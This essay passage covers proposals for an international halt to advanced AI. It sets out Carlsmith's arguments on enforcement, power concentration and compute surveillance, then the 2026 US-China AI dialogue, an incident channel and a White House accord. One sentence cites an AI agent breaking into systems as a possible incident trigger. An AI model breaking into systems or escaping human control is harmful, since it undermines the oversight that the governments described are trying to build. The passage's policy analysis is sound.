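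The two countries could share all their methods openly, which would cancel the leader's advantage. They could stop approving new systems, but then the halt would have no way to end. Or they could leave development to a single joint project or to one dominant country, but then whoever owned the AI would also judge whether it was safe. Carlsmith is especially concerned about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforces restraint through overwhelming military power based on AI.

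He also gives the main replies. Unrestrained development can concentrate power too, in a company or government that wins the race. A halt would give countries time to build checks and balances suited to advanced AI. Even a government that doubted AI would escape control might join the halt to prevent a rival from seeking military supremacy. Governments could also spread oversight over several independent bodies, make their operations public, and set dates when their powers expire.

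Such safeguards look useful against an international agency, which depends on its members for money and staff. They are much less convincing against a dominant country, because nobody could make it give up powers that had expired. Carlsmith mentions that AI tools might someday check a safety case without revealing its secrets to either side. If they worked, governments could approve new systems without merging their projects, though both sides would first have to trust the tools.

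A related objection is that monitoring all compute would let governments spy on people. Inspectors who could see what every large data centre was doing might also see who used it and for what. Carlsmith finds such monitoring somewhat frightening, but much less so than the surveillance governments would need to be confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research. They might have to watch people's conversations and private computers as well as data centres.

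Defenders of compute monitoring reply that it need not intrude on ordinary users. Inspectors could measure how a data centre's chips communicate without reading customers' messages, and MIRI's draft exempts anyone with fewer than 16 H100s, though that exemption would have to shrink as training methods improved. A more durable reply is to accept a shorter halt. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute and tightened its limits over time could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous projects for at least a few years, even without reliable control over research. He considers those years the most valuable for alignment work. A halt meant to last decades can't be defended this way, because it would eventually require the surveillance that people fear.

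### The talks and promises of 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability.

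The warning channel addresses part of the question about breaches. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects one trigger for a warning to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which of these to tell each other about. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

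The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This exchange could eventually help them agree on what counts as safe. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the September dialogue, and the two countries scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

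Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

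The talks also depend on a shaky relationship between the United States and China. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In November, China extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States by only two months, and Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a tariff dispute could interrupt it. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He added that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

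In the United States, six companies signed a White House accord at the end of September. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, work with outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the staff who run the controls, as Aktuálně.cz reported in *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce*. They later agreed that each would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and set minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The oversight committee is also to meet by that January date.

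Outside auditors are better than a company checking its own work. But each company's committee is part of its own board, and the commitments reported so far concern controls on models rather than who may build stronger ones. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out a body with authority over American companies. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

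The American public has looked more willing to wait than its president. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the 64% includes both people who would accept a restart and people who never would. The poll also predates the incidents and pauses of 2026. By early 2026, according to Rost, more than 133,000 people had signed the institute's statement on superintelligence, and the British House of Lords had debated a moratorium. The signatures and a poll in one country show that a halt has some support, but a body that governed AI for the whole world would also need the consent of people who have not been asked.
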